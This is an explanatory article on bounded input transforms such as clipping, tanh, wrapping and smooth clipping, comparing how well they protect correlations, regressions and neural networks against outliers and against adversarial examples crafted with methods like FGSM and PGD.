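# Bounded input transforms as a defence against outliers and adversarial examples

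## What a bounded transform does to one extreme value and to many small changes

A bounded transform is a function that keeps its output within a fixed range however large its input. Statisticians and engineers apply these functions to data before a model uses it, by cutting values off at a limit, squeezing them through an S-shaped curve, or rounding them to a few levels. Before machine learning existed, statisticians used them to stop a few extreme measurements from dominating an average or a correlation. Neural network researchers later tried them as a defence against inputs deliberately altered to make a network err.

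A faulty sensor may report one absurd number, while an attacker may shift every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see. Limiting each value removes most of the harm from the absurd number, but on its own it does very little against the attacker's changes.

### The transforms

Learned models work on features, which are numbers that describe a case, such as a person's income or the brightness of a pixel. Analysts commonly standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 is a typical value and values above 3 or below −3 are rare. The mean and standard deviation react strongly to outliers, which are values far from the bulk of the data. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2017) therefore sets the scale by the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it agrees with the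 standard deviation on bell-shaped data.

Clipping is the simplest bounded transform. With a limit c, it computes min(c, max(−c, x)), which leaves values between −c and c unchanged and replaces values outside that range with the nearer limit. In statistics, the same formula is called Huber's ψ function, and winsorizing is a variant that takes its limits from percentiles of the data. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) recommends a one-sided version for the units inside a neural network, the bounded ReLU, as part of a defence. It outputs 0 for negative inputs, the input itself up to a cut-off t, and t for anything larger.

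S-shaped curves also keep the output within fixed limits, but they have no corners. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The logistic sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0. They are the same curve, shifted and rescaled, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. The curve is close to a straight line near 0 and nearly flat far from 0, where a change in the input barely changes the output. Engineers call this saturation.

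Rounding replaces each value with the nearest of a fixed set of levels. For a pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and k evenly spaced levels, the formula is round((k − 1)x)/(k − 1). With k = 2, every pixel turns black or white.

Redescending functions stay close to their input near the centre but return to zero far from it, so that extreme values have no influence. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw propose one called the wrapping function. It equals z when |z| is at most b, q₁ tanh(q₂(c − |z|)) · sign(z) when |z| is between b and c, and 0 beyond c, where b and c determine the constants q₁ and q₂. With the default values b = 1.5 and c = 4, it leaves 86.6% of normally distributed data unchanged, shrinks a value of 3, and sets a value of 1,000 to 0. Clipping would set the 1,000 to the limit, where it would still have some influence.

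Of these transforms, only tanh and the sigmoid are invertible, because they rise everywhere and so never give two inputs the same output. Clipping at 3 turns both 5 and 500 into 3, rounding gives all values near a level the same output, and wrapping can give a far value the same output as an average one. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw rely on the invertibility of tanh when they test whether two variables are independent, since an invertible transform cannot remove a dependence. For a defender, invertibility is a drawback, because later layers can in principle undo whatever tanh does to an input. On a computer, however, tanh stops being invertible for very large values, since standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(20) to exactly 1.

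### Accidents, attacks and budgets

An outlier in the training data alters the model. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw note that a single far outlier can turn a correlation of 0.9 into zero or −0.9, and the error carries into every later conclusion based on that correlation. An outlier at prediction time affects only the prediction for that case, because the model no longer changes.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They attribute this to the linear parts from which such models are built, which make predictions more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. A network of radial basis function (RBF) units,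 which respond only near a particular point and fall to zero elsewhere, made no such error. RBF units resemble a redescending transform in this respect, but the paper also reports that they generalise poorly.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which the attacker starts from a natural input x and looks for an x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from x is at most some small ε. This attacker changes inputs at prediction time. Planting bad records in the training set is a separate problem, which Zantedeschi and colleagues, for example, exclude from the start.

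The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. The symbol δ denotes the list of changes to the n features.

- The ℓ∞ budget limits the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. Every feature may move, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), so the attacker can trade one big change for many small ones.
- The ℓ0 budget limits how many features change at all and leaves the size of each change open.

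Most work on images uses ℓ∞, because a tiny change to every pixel tends to be invisible. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for features that take only the values 0 and 1, and point out that for malware the size of the change may hardly matter, as long as the altered program still does harm. They concede that such budgets match real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model which fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

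Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defences, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) places grey-box access between these and adds a no-box attacker, who cannot query the model. When a defence is a simple function on the inputs, it matters most whether the attacker knows the function is there. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should assume that the method is public. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Researchers who attack their own defences adaptively often do so too weakly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr,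 Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks on them.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as early accounts had proposed. A linear model is enough to show the argument. It multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the products to get a score, w·x. An attacker who adds a change η to the input changes the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, no feature can change by more than ε, so the score rises most when every feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, giving η = ε · sign(w). With n features and weights of average magnitude m, the score then rises by εmn.

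The shift in the score grows in direct proportion to the number of features, even though the budget ε stays fixed. An attacker can therefore make tiny changes to hundreds of thousands of pixel values in an image, each perhaps below the precision of the camera, and choose their signs so that they all shift the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression (a linear score followed by a sigmoid) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits easily.

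The evidence that neural networks share this weakness of linear models is empirical. Designers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train, and for the same reason they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly out of saturation. If a network is nearly linear around an input, the method for perturbing a linear model's input should work on it too. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it does on several kinds of network. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image changed the predicted class of a photograph.

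### One feature by 1,000, or 1,000 features by 0.1

A linear score with 1,000 standardised features, each with a weight of 0.05, is 0 when every feature is 0. If one feature jumps to 1,000, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point or a broken sensor, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Clipping at ±3 replaces the 1,000 with 3, so the score rises by 0.15.

If every feature instead moves by 0.1, each contributes a negligible 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together they add 5. Clipping removes none of this because every change is well below the limit. Tanh reduces each 0.1 to 0.0997, which lowers the total only to 4.98.

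| Transform of each feature | One feature moves from 0 to 1,000 | All 1,000 features move from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 |
| Clipping at ±3 | 0.15 | 5 |
| tanh | 0.05 | 4.98 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| Wrapping (b = 1.5, c = 4) | 0 | 5 |
| Rounding to whole numbers from −3 to 3 | 0.15 | 0 |

The single jump has an ℓ0 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 1,000. The spread-out change has an ℓ0 size of 1,000, an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 length of only about 3.2. Clipping makes it harder to attack through a few features. Without a transform, an attacker can gain 5 points by moving one feature to 100. With clipping at ±3, the same gain requires pushing 34 features to the limit. Clipping doesn't hinder an attacker who can move all the features a little.

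The sigmoid and rounding entries in the right-hand column look like exceptions. The sigmoid's 1.25 comes from a change of scale, since the curve has a slope of one quarter at 0, and larger weights cancel it. Rounding erases the change completely here only because every feature sits exactly on a level. If the features were spread evenly between levels, a push of 0.1 would carry about 100 of the 1,000 across a rounding threshold. Each of those would jump by a whole unit and add 0.05, so the total would again be about 5. Whether rounding helps therefore depends on whether the data cluster near the levels.

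The direction of the small changes matters as much as their size. If each feature moved by 0.1 up or down at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.16. An attack with changes of the same size moves the score thirty times as far, because it chooses the direction of each change according to the feature's weight so that the contributions add up. This explains why training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the attack's size added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

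Whether a shift of 5 changes the decision depends on how much the score varies on ordinary data. If the 1,000 features vary independently, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.6, and a shift of 5 takes a typical case well outside the normal range. If the features all rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 50, and a shift of 5 is minor. So high dimension alone does not make a linear model fragile. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues similarly that one can define classes of images on which linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. It attributes adversarial examples to a decision boundary that lies close to the data because the model has overfitted, and argues that strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, reduces the problem.

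According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the representations overlap, and an attacker can disturb one feature by slightly changing the many others that share its neurons. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, adds that training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same neurons, but still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. The rival accounts differ on why a network is so sensitive to certain combinations of small changes, but none of them gives a reason to think that a bounded transform with a limit far outside the normal range of the data would remove those changes.

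### Slope, and what retraining does to it

The table covers features that start at 0. For other starting points the chain rule of calculus gives the answer. If a model f receives g(x) in place of x, its sensitivity to feature i is the model's own sensitivity to that input multiplied by the slope of the transform:

∂f(g(x))/∂xᵢ = (∂f/∂gᵢ) · g′(xᵢ)

Clipping has a slope of 1 inside the limits and 0 outside them. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which equals 1 at 0, about 0.42 at 1 and about 0.07 at 2. If all 1,000 features of the example moved from 2 to 2.1, the score would rise by 0.32 with tanh, compared with 5 on raw inputs. But few standardised features are that far from 0. The slope of tanh averages about 0.61 over a standard normal distribution, so the attack that gained 5 points on raw inputs would gain roughly 3 if the model's weights stayed the same.

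The weights rarely stay the same after a transform is added, because the model is normally trained on the transformed data. A model fitted to raw inputs may do badly on squeezed ones. The transform's slope shrinks the ordinary differences between classes along with the attacker's small changes, so training has to push the scores apart again to fit the labels, most directly by enlarging the weights. In the sigmoid row, multiplying each weight by four, from 0.05 to 0.2, makes the spread-out change add 5.00 points again. The single runaway feature then adds 0.1, which is still tiny beside 50. Retraining therefore restores the sensitivity to small changes but keeps most of the protection against the extreme value.

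Goodfellow and colleagues saw a related effect when they perturbed the hidden layers of networks by a fixed amount during training. Networks whose units had no upper limit learned very large activations, which made the perturbation small by comparison. A penalty on large weights would oppose this growth, but it also restrains the useful signal. In their experiments on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' magnitudes) with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data, and smaller penalties brought no benefit.

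Larger weights do not undo the transform's protection if it is flat where the data lie and steep in the gap between them. Most pixels in a scanned digit are almost black or almost white, so rounding at one half keeps the full difference between ink and paper but removes a change of 0.25 to a pixel that started at 0 or 1. A photograph has no such gap because it contains many intermediate tones.

A bound on the output is a weaker guarantee than a low slope, though the literature sometimes presents it as sufficient. Zantedeschi and colleagues worry that a small perturbation can accumulate from layer to layer. For ordinary ReLU units, they limit the change in the output to M‖Δx‖, where Δx is the perturbation and M is a product of constants that depend on the learned weights. For bounded units, they give a limit of t‖1‖, the cut-off times the length of a vector of ones, which holds whatever the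 weights are. But this limit doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation either, so it is the same for a change of 0.001 as for a change of 1,000. In the linear example, clipping at ±3 confines the score to the range from −150 to 150, which is too wide to prevent a shift of 5.

An attacker can also use the chain rule. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that when a defence puts a smooth function in front of a classifier, differentiating through both is often enough to defeat the defence. Where the function's slope is almost zero, the gradient may carry too little information to guide an attack, even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

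### Two standard attacks

Most experiments on adversarial examples measure robustness with one of two procedures, both of which use the gradient of the loss, which training reduces. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes that gradient once with respect to the input and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). This is exactly the worst case under an ℓ∞ budget for a linear model, and an approximation that takes little compute for a network. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, it still reduced an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3 per pixel.

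Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size. It starts from a random point within the budget and recomputes the gradient after each step. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the result back to the nearest permitted input. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they trained with 7 steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

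Whether a defence appears to work can depend on whether it is tested with FGSM or PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was a demonstration of linearity, not a serious test, and that many defences stop it almost perfectly but remain open to stronger attacks. Even a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack did worse under PGD than under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. PGD is still in regular use, for instance in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025).

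## Wrapping extreme values before estimating correlations

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are wrong, has the most complete theory of bounded transforms. Its simplest models are single numbers, such as a correlation, so statisticians can calculate a transform's benefits and drawbacks exactly.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation standardises two variables and averages the products of their paired values. A case 3 standard deviations above the mean on one variable and 3 below it on the other has a product of −9, and a case at 10 and −10 has a product of −100. Nothing limits the product, so a single case can outweigh all the others.

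### Influence, breakdown and efficiency

The influence function measures how strongly a tiny amount of contamination at one point z moves an estimate T. If F is the clean population and Δ_z a population concentrated entirely at z, then

IF(z) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_z) − T(F)] / t.

A small share t of bad data at z shifts the estimate by about t · IF(z), where IF is the influence function. *Resistant Inference in Instrumental Variable Models* (2024) explains that if the influence function is unbounded, even a small share of contamination can cause unlimited bias. Statisticians call the largest absolute value of the influence function the gross-error sensitivity.

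For two uncorrelated, normally distributed variables, the influence of a point (x, y) on the Pearson correlation is simply xy. One case in 1,000 at (10, −10) shifts the correlation by about −0.1. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that if both variables first pass through a bounded, symmetric transform ψ, the influence becomes

IF(x, y) = ψ(x)ψ(y) / E[ψ′]²,

where E[ψ′] is the average slope of the transform over normal data. The numerator can no longer grow without limit. The denominator corrects for the shrinking that a low slope causes, so nobody can make an estimate look robust just by rescaling the data.

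The breakdown value, which concerns larger amounts of contamination, is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) gives the example that one corrupt value can ruin a mean, while ruining a median takes half the data. Because a correlation is bounded, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw start from two identical variables, whose correlation is 1, and look for the smallest share of contamination that can reduce it to zero. This share is V/(V + M²), where V is the variance of the transformed clean data and M is the largest value the transform can produce.

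Efficiency measures how much precision a robust estimate keeps on clean data. It is the variance of the ordinary estimate divided by the variance of the robust one. At 89% efficiency, an analyst needs about 112 clean cases to make the robust correlation as precise as the ordinary one is with 100.

### From standardising to wrapping

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's procedure treats each variable separately. It first estimates the variable's scale by the rescaled median distance from the median, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). It then takes a robust centre, which starts from the median and gives distant values little or no weight. Subtracting the centre and dividing by the scale gives a standardised value z, which then goes through the wrapping function. With the default limits b = 1.5 and c = 4, the function's middle piece is

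1.541 · tanh(0.862 · (4 − |z|)) · sign(z).

The wrapping function leaves values within 1.5 of the centre unchanged, then curves back to 0 at c = 4, so that 2 becomes 1.45, 3 becomes 1.07 and 3.5 becomes 0.63. Its shape comes from a 1981 result by Hampel, Rousseeuw and Ronchetti. Among symmetric functions that are 0 beyond c, it gives the most precise estimate of a variable's centre for a given limit on how much contamination can inflate the variance.

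The last step converts the wrapped values back to their original units and passes them to an ordinary method. Missing values are set to the variable's centre, and discrete variables are left unchanged. Because wrapping changes only a minority of the values, a linear relation between two variables stays largely linear, unlike with methods that replace values by their ranks.

The figures below, from Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's paper, compare the options. Spearman's correlation uses ranks, normal scores replace each rank with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank, and the quadrant correlation keeps only the sign of each value.

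| Transform | Breakdown value | Efficiency | Gross-error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Pearson) | 0% | 100% | unlimited |
| Signs only (quadrant) | 50% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| Ranks (Spearman) | 20.6% | 91.2% | 3.14 |
| Normal scores | 12.4% | 100% | unlimited |
| tanh | 28.3% | 86.6% | 2.73 |
| Clipping at 1.64 | 23.5% | 95.0% | 3.34 |
| Clipping at 1.28 | 29.2% | 88.9% | 2.57 |
| Wrapping, b = 1.5, c = 4 | 25.1% | 89.0% | 3.16 |
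| Wrapping, b = 1.3, c = 4 | 28.1% | 84.4% | 2.79 |

Clipping at 1.28 has the same efficiency as the default wrapping, a higher breakdown value and a lower sensitivity. But breakdown value and sensitivity both describe the worst placement of bad data. Wrapping is harmed most by bad values 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, which look like ordinary ones, whereas clipping is harmed most by any value beyond its limit, including the wildly wrong ones that faulty sensors and typing errors produce.

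A simulation by Raymaekers and Rousseeuw supports this. They generated samples of 100 cases with positive or zero correlation and added 10% of outliers near (k, −k) and (−k, k), where outliers lower the estimated correlation most. The methods performed about equally at k = 2. At k = 3 wrapping had the smallest error of all the transforms in the table, and at k = 5 the outliers had almost no effect on it. On clean data, wrapping underestimated the correlation slightly more than clipping did. Wrapping is therefore the better choice against large accidental errors, but an attacker who knew b could place bad records where wrapping does not reduce them.

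Winsorising, which clips at percentiles of the data, behaves much like fixed clipping as long as the data are clean. For a standard normal distribution, clipping at the 5th and 95th percentiles means clipping at −1.64 and 1.64. But the analyst has to guess the share of outliers in advance. If 6% of the values are corrupt and all of them are too high, the 95th percentile is a corrupt value, and winsorising leaves most of the damage.

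### One corrupted cell

Suppose nine cases have x-values from 1 to 9 and y-values of 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 7, 6, 9 and 8. Their correlation is 0.93. Someone enters the first y-value as 200 instead of 2. The recorded y-values have a median of 6 and a MAD of 2.97. This example uses the median as the centre for simplicity.

| x | y as recorded | y standardised | Clipped at ±1.5 | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
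| 1 | 200 | 65.43 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.69 | −1.50 | −1.48 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The x-values all lie within 1.35 robust standard deviations of their median, so neither clipping nor wrapping changes them. The single wrong entry changes the Pearson correlation from 0.93 to −0.52. Clipping raises it to only 0.32 and ranking to only 0.35, because both still leave the corrupted value as the highest y in the data, paired with the lowest x. Wrapping raises it to 0.73. It doesn't recover the original 0.93 because it moves the corrupted value to the centre, while the true value was well below the centre.

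Outliers can be valid measurements. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw analysed 47 stars in the direction of the constellation Cygnus, including four red giants that follow a different pattern from the rest. The ordinary correlation between the logarithms of temperature and light intensity is −0.21, but the wrapped correlation is 0.57, which matches the upward trend of the majority. When they measured each star's distance from the wrapped fit using its original values, the four giants stood out clearly. With the ordinary mean and covariance, the giants were near the outlier threshold because their values had shifted the fit towards them.

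The method also works at a much larger scale. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw looked for the main pattern of variation across 230 frames of a parking lot video, each consisting of 921,600 colour values. Two men walking through the scene were the outliers. After wrapping, the pattern described essentially the background, whereas without a transform it also contained traces of the men. Clipping at the same value of 1.5 gave a result between these two.

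### Outliers can set the scale

The method depends on the robust standardisation in the first step. If the recorded y-values in the example are standardised with their ordinary mean of 27 and standard deviation of 64.9, the value of 200 lies only 2.66 standard deviations from the mean, and wrapping reduces it to 1.26 rather than 0. The eight correct values all fall between −0.41 and −0.27. The correlation after wrapping is −0.49, hardly better than the −0.52 without it.

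A larger error would have gone undetected too. In a sample of n values, no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value increases the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean. For nine values the limit is 2.67. If the analyst standardises with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, wrapping with c = 4 can't set any value to zero in a sample of fewer than 18.

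Large samples remove this ceiling for a single outlier but not for a group. If 10% of the values are at the same distant point, each lies at most 3 standard deviations from the mean, however far away the point is and however large the sample. The median and the MAD tolerate contamination of almost half the values, so they keep the scale close to that of the good data. Developers of neural networks face the same choice when they scale numerical columns.

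### Values that are extreme only in combination

Treating each column separately suits data in which individual entries are wrong. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) distinguishes these outlying cells from outlying cases, whose entire row is suspect. If 5% of cells are wrong at random, 51% of cases contain at least one wrong cell when there are 14 variables, and 97% when there are 70. With 70 variables, methods that discard or downweight whole cases therefore have few clean cases left to use, while transforming each cell keeps the good entries in every row.

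Wrapping transforms each column separately, so it cannot detect values that are unusual only in relation to other columns. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with data on 297 cars. One car had a recorded acceleration time of 0 seconds, which is obviously wrong from that column alone. The width of the Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable among all the cars and looks too small only given its top speed and acceleration. Wrapping would leave such a value almost unchanged.

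The effect can be large when variables are strongly correlated. If two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.95, a case at (1.4, −1.4) has an ordinary value on each, so wrapping does not alter it, but it lies almost nine standard deviations from the line along which the data vary. For the same reason, a limit on each feature does not stop the many small changes that moved the linear score in the earlier example.

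Some statistical methods look at all columns together. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), for example, searches for the subset of cases with the most compact joint distribution and can find outlying cases that no single column reveals. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw recommend methods of this kind for up to about 20 variables. With 500 variables, MCD took 1,599 seconds on their laptop, compared with 0.28 seconds for wrapping, and it does not work when there are at least as many variables as cases.

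Looking in every direction also has a statistical drawback. Hubert and colleagues prove that any estimate of a centre that treats all directions alike, so that rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way, breaks down when about 1/d of the cells in each of d columns are bad. Changing one cell in every row, by attack or accident, can move the entire data set to a distant plane. An estimate must therefore treat the original columns differently from other directions to be robust to bad cells.

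A compromise is to predict each cell from the columns correlated with it and flag the cells that deviate from their predictions. The DetectDeviatingCells algorithm does this and flags the width of the Fiat. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw use wrapping in a faster version of the algorithm to find the correlated columns before the search begins, so wrapping doesn't have to catch every outlier by itself.

### Extreme predictors in regression

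Regression predicts a response y from predictors x. In *RobPy*, a software package for robust statistics, Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024) distinguish vertical outliers from leverage points. Vertical outliers have ordinary predictors but a response far from the fit, while leverage points have extreme predictors. A good leverage point lies near the line that fits the rest of the data, and a bad one lies far from it.

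The classic robust remedy limits the effect of each residual, the gap between the predicted and the actual response. Huber's loss grows with the square of small residuals but only linearly for large ones, so its derivative ℓ′ is the clipping function. With n cases, the fitted coefficients β solve

Σ ℓ′(xᵢ·β − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

Each term in the sum is a capped residual multiplied by the predictor x, which is not capped. If the cap is 1, a case with x = 1,000 can add 1,000 to the sum, as much as 1,000 cases with x = 1 whose residuals have all reached the cap. The fit moves towards the extreme case until that case's residual is small and it no longer looks like an outlier.

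Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, gives the corresponding influence function, which contains the same product of ℓ′ and x. The function is bounded in y when ℓ′ is bounded, but it is not bounded in x. For convex losses, including Huber's, the breakdown value is 1/n, so a single bad case can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) reports the same value for least absolute deviations, which resists unusual responses better than least squares does.

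Some losses stop growing once a residual is large enough, so a case far from the fit stops influencing it. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that, among the methods it examines, only those with such a bounded loss resist leverage points. Loh's formula suggests that this resistance is limited, because a case with an extreme predictor and a moderate residual still enters with the full weight of its x. These losses are also non-convex, so a search for the best fit can end in a poor local solution. Loh fits with a convex loss first and starts the non-convex search from that solution.

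Another remedy is to limit the predictor's contribution directly. Mallows' method multiplies each term by a weight such as min(1, b/‖x‖), so the weighted predictor never exceeds length b. This clips the length of the vector x only where it multiplies the residual. The residual itself still uses the original x, so good leverage points keep their small residuals. For example, if y = 2x, a valid case with x = 10 and y = 20 still has a residual of 0 under Mallows' method. Clipping x at 3 before fitting would raise that residual to 14, and wrapping x to 0 would raise it to 20.

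Extreme predictor values also distort a finished model's predictions for new cases, because the model multiplies each bad cell by its coefficient. A review by Hubert and colleagues describes cellLTS, which replaces an outlying cell with a value estimated from the case's other cells before making the prediction. In simulations it predicted better than earlier methods, although two of the review's three authors also devised cellLTS.

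## Smooth clipping of numerical columns in tabular networks

Statisticians can calculate an outlier's effect on a correlation with a simple formula, but no comparably simple formula exists for a neural network trained on tabular data (the rows and columns of a spreadsheet or database). Researchers therefore train the same network with different transforms on many data sets and compare the errors. They usually measure accuracy on data that nobody has tampered with.

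The choice of transform matters much more for networks than for decision trees, the main alternative on tabular data. A tree only compares each value with a threshold, so a transform that preserves order has almost no effect on it. In a network, a single huge value can disrupt both training and predictions.

### A smooth limit at three

Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, introduced RealMLP, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain network of fully connected layers. It adds many small improvements to the standard design, starting with the preprocessing of each numerical column. If a column has median q½ and quartiles q¼ and q¾, RealMLP replaces each value x with f(z), where

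z = (x − q½) / (q¾ − q¼) and f(z) = z / √(1 + (z/3)²).

The first step is robust scaling, which keeps outliers from setting the scale for the other values. The second is smooth clipping, which keeps the result between −3 and 3. Suppose a column of incomes has a median of 40,000 and an interquartile range of 25,000.

| Income | z | Smooth clipping, f(z) | Clipping at ±3 | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
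| 65,000 | 1 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 115,000 | 3 | 2.121 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 290,000 | 10 | 2.873 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 25,040,000 | 1,000 | 2.99999 | 3 | almost 0 |

For normally distributed data, the distance between the quartiles is 1.35 standard deviations, so z = 3 lies about four standard deviations from the centre. Nearly all such data fall where the curve is still fairly steep. Like tanh, the function is invertible, but it approaches its limit more slowly, so a network can still distinguish, though only barely, between large values and implausibly large ones. Its outputs for z = 10 and z = 1,000 differ by 0.127, compared with 0.008 for 3 · tanh(z/3), which has the same limits and the same slope at 0.

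RealMLP's scaling is vulnerable to outliers when a column's two quartiles are equal, as they are when 80% of the entries are zero. Because it cannot divide by their difference, RealMLP multiplies by 2/(maximum − minimum) instead, and a single outlier can determine the maximum. If the genuine entries reach 100 and someone mistypes one as 1,000,000, 100 becomes 0.0002 and the mistyped value becomes 1.66. The differences between the genuine entries are then so small that the network can hardly use them.

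### The separate effects of scaling and clipping

Holzmüller and colleagues compared several transforms on 71 classification and 47 regression data sets, each with 1,847 to 48,204 rows. They randomly split each data set into training, validation and test rows ten times. For classification, the error is the share of test rows the network misclassifies. For regression, it is the root mean squared error (RMSE) divided by the standard deviation of the target, so always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

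The benchmark score is a shifted geometric mean of these errors, computed by adding 0.01 to each error, averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the average. The score therefore depends on relative improvements. Reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers that data set's contribution by a third, while reducing it from 0.42 to 0.41 lowers the contribution by about 2%.

The table gives the percentage by which each alternative scored worse than robust scaling with smooth clipping, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Holzmüller and colleagues used a simplified RealMLP for this comparison. The quantile transform replaces each value with its normal score, as in the earlier comparison of correlations.

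| Transform | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scaling alone | 0.5 [−0.4, 1.4] | 9.5 [4.4, 14.8] |
| Standardisation with smooth clipping | 1.6 [0.9, 2.2] | 1.2 [0.6, 1.8] |
| Standardisation alone | 2.1 [1.2, 3.0] | 8.8 [3.9, 13.9] |
| Quantile transform | 2.3 [1.5, 3.2] | 6.3 [5.5, 7.0] |
| Quantile transform, variant with added noise | 2.6 [1.5, 3.7] | 2.6 [0.4, 4.8] |

In regression, almost all the benefit comes from clipping. Adding it to ordinary standardisation cuts the disadvantage from 8.8% to 1.2%, whereas robust scaling without clipping does no better than standardisation. In classification, the scaling matters more, and the interval for robust scaling alone includes zero. One likely reason is that RMSE squares each error, so a very inaccurate prediction has a large effect, whereas in classification it counts as only one mistake.

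The classification gains are small in absolute terms. A score 2.1% worse corresponds to an error rate of about 10.2% instead of 10%. The comparison also favours the winner somewhat, because Holzmüller and colleagues developed RealMLP on these same data sets. The intervals cover only the variation between random splits, so they do not show how the transforms would rank on other data.

A fairer test puts the preprocessing into networks designed by others and includes data sets not used to tune RealMLP. Holzmüller and colleagues ran this test with a standard MLP, a ResNet (a network with shortcuts between layers) and TabR, which looks up similar training rows before predicting. All three normally use the quantile transform with added noise. The figures below show how much the error fell after the switch, as a percentage of the standard MLP's original score.

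| Network | Tuning data, classification | Tuning data, regression | New data, classification | New data, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet | 3.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| TabR | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Only TabR improved consistently with smooth clipping. The quantile transform already limits outliers, so the comparison is between two ways of limiting them, and neither is better in every case. Holzmüller and colleagues suggest trying both.

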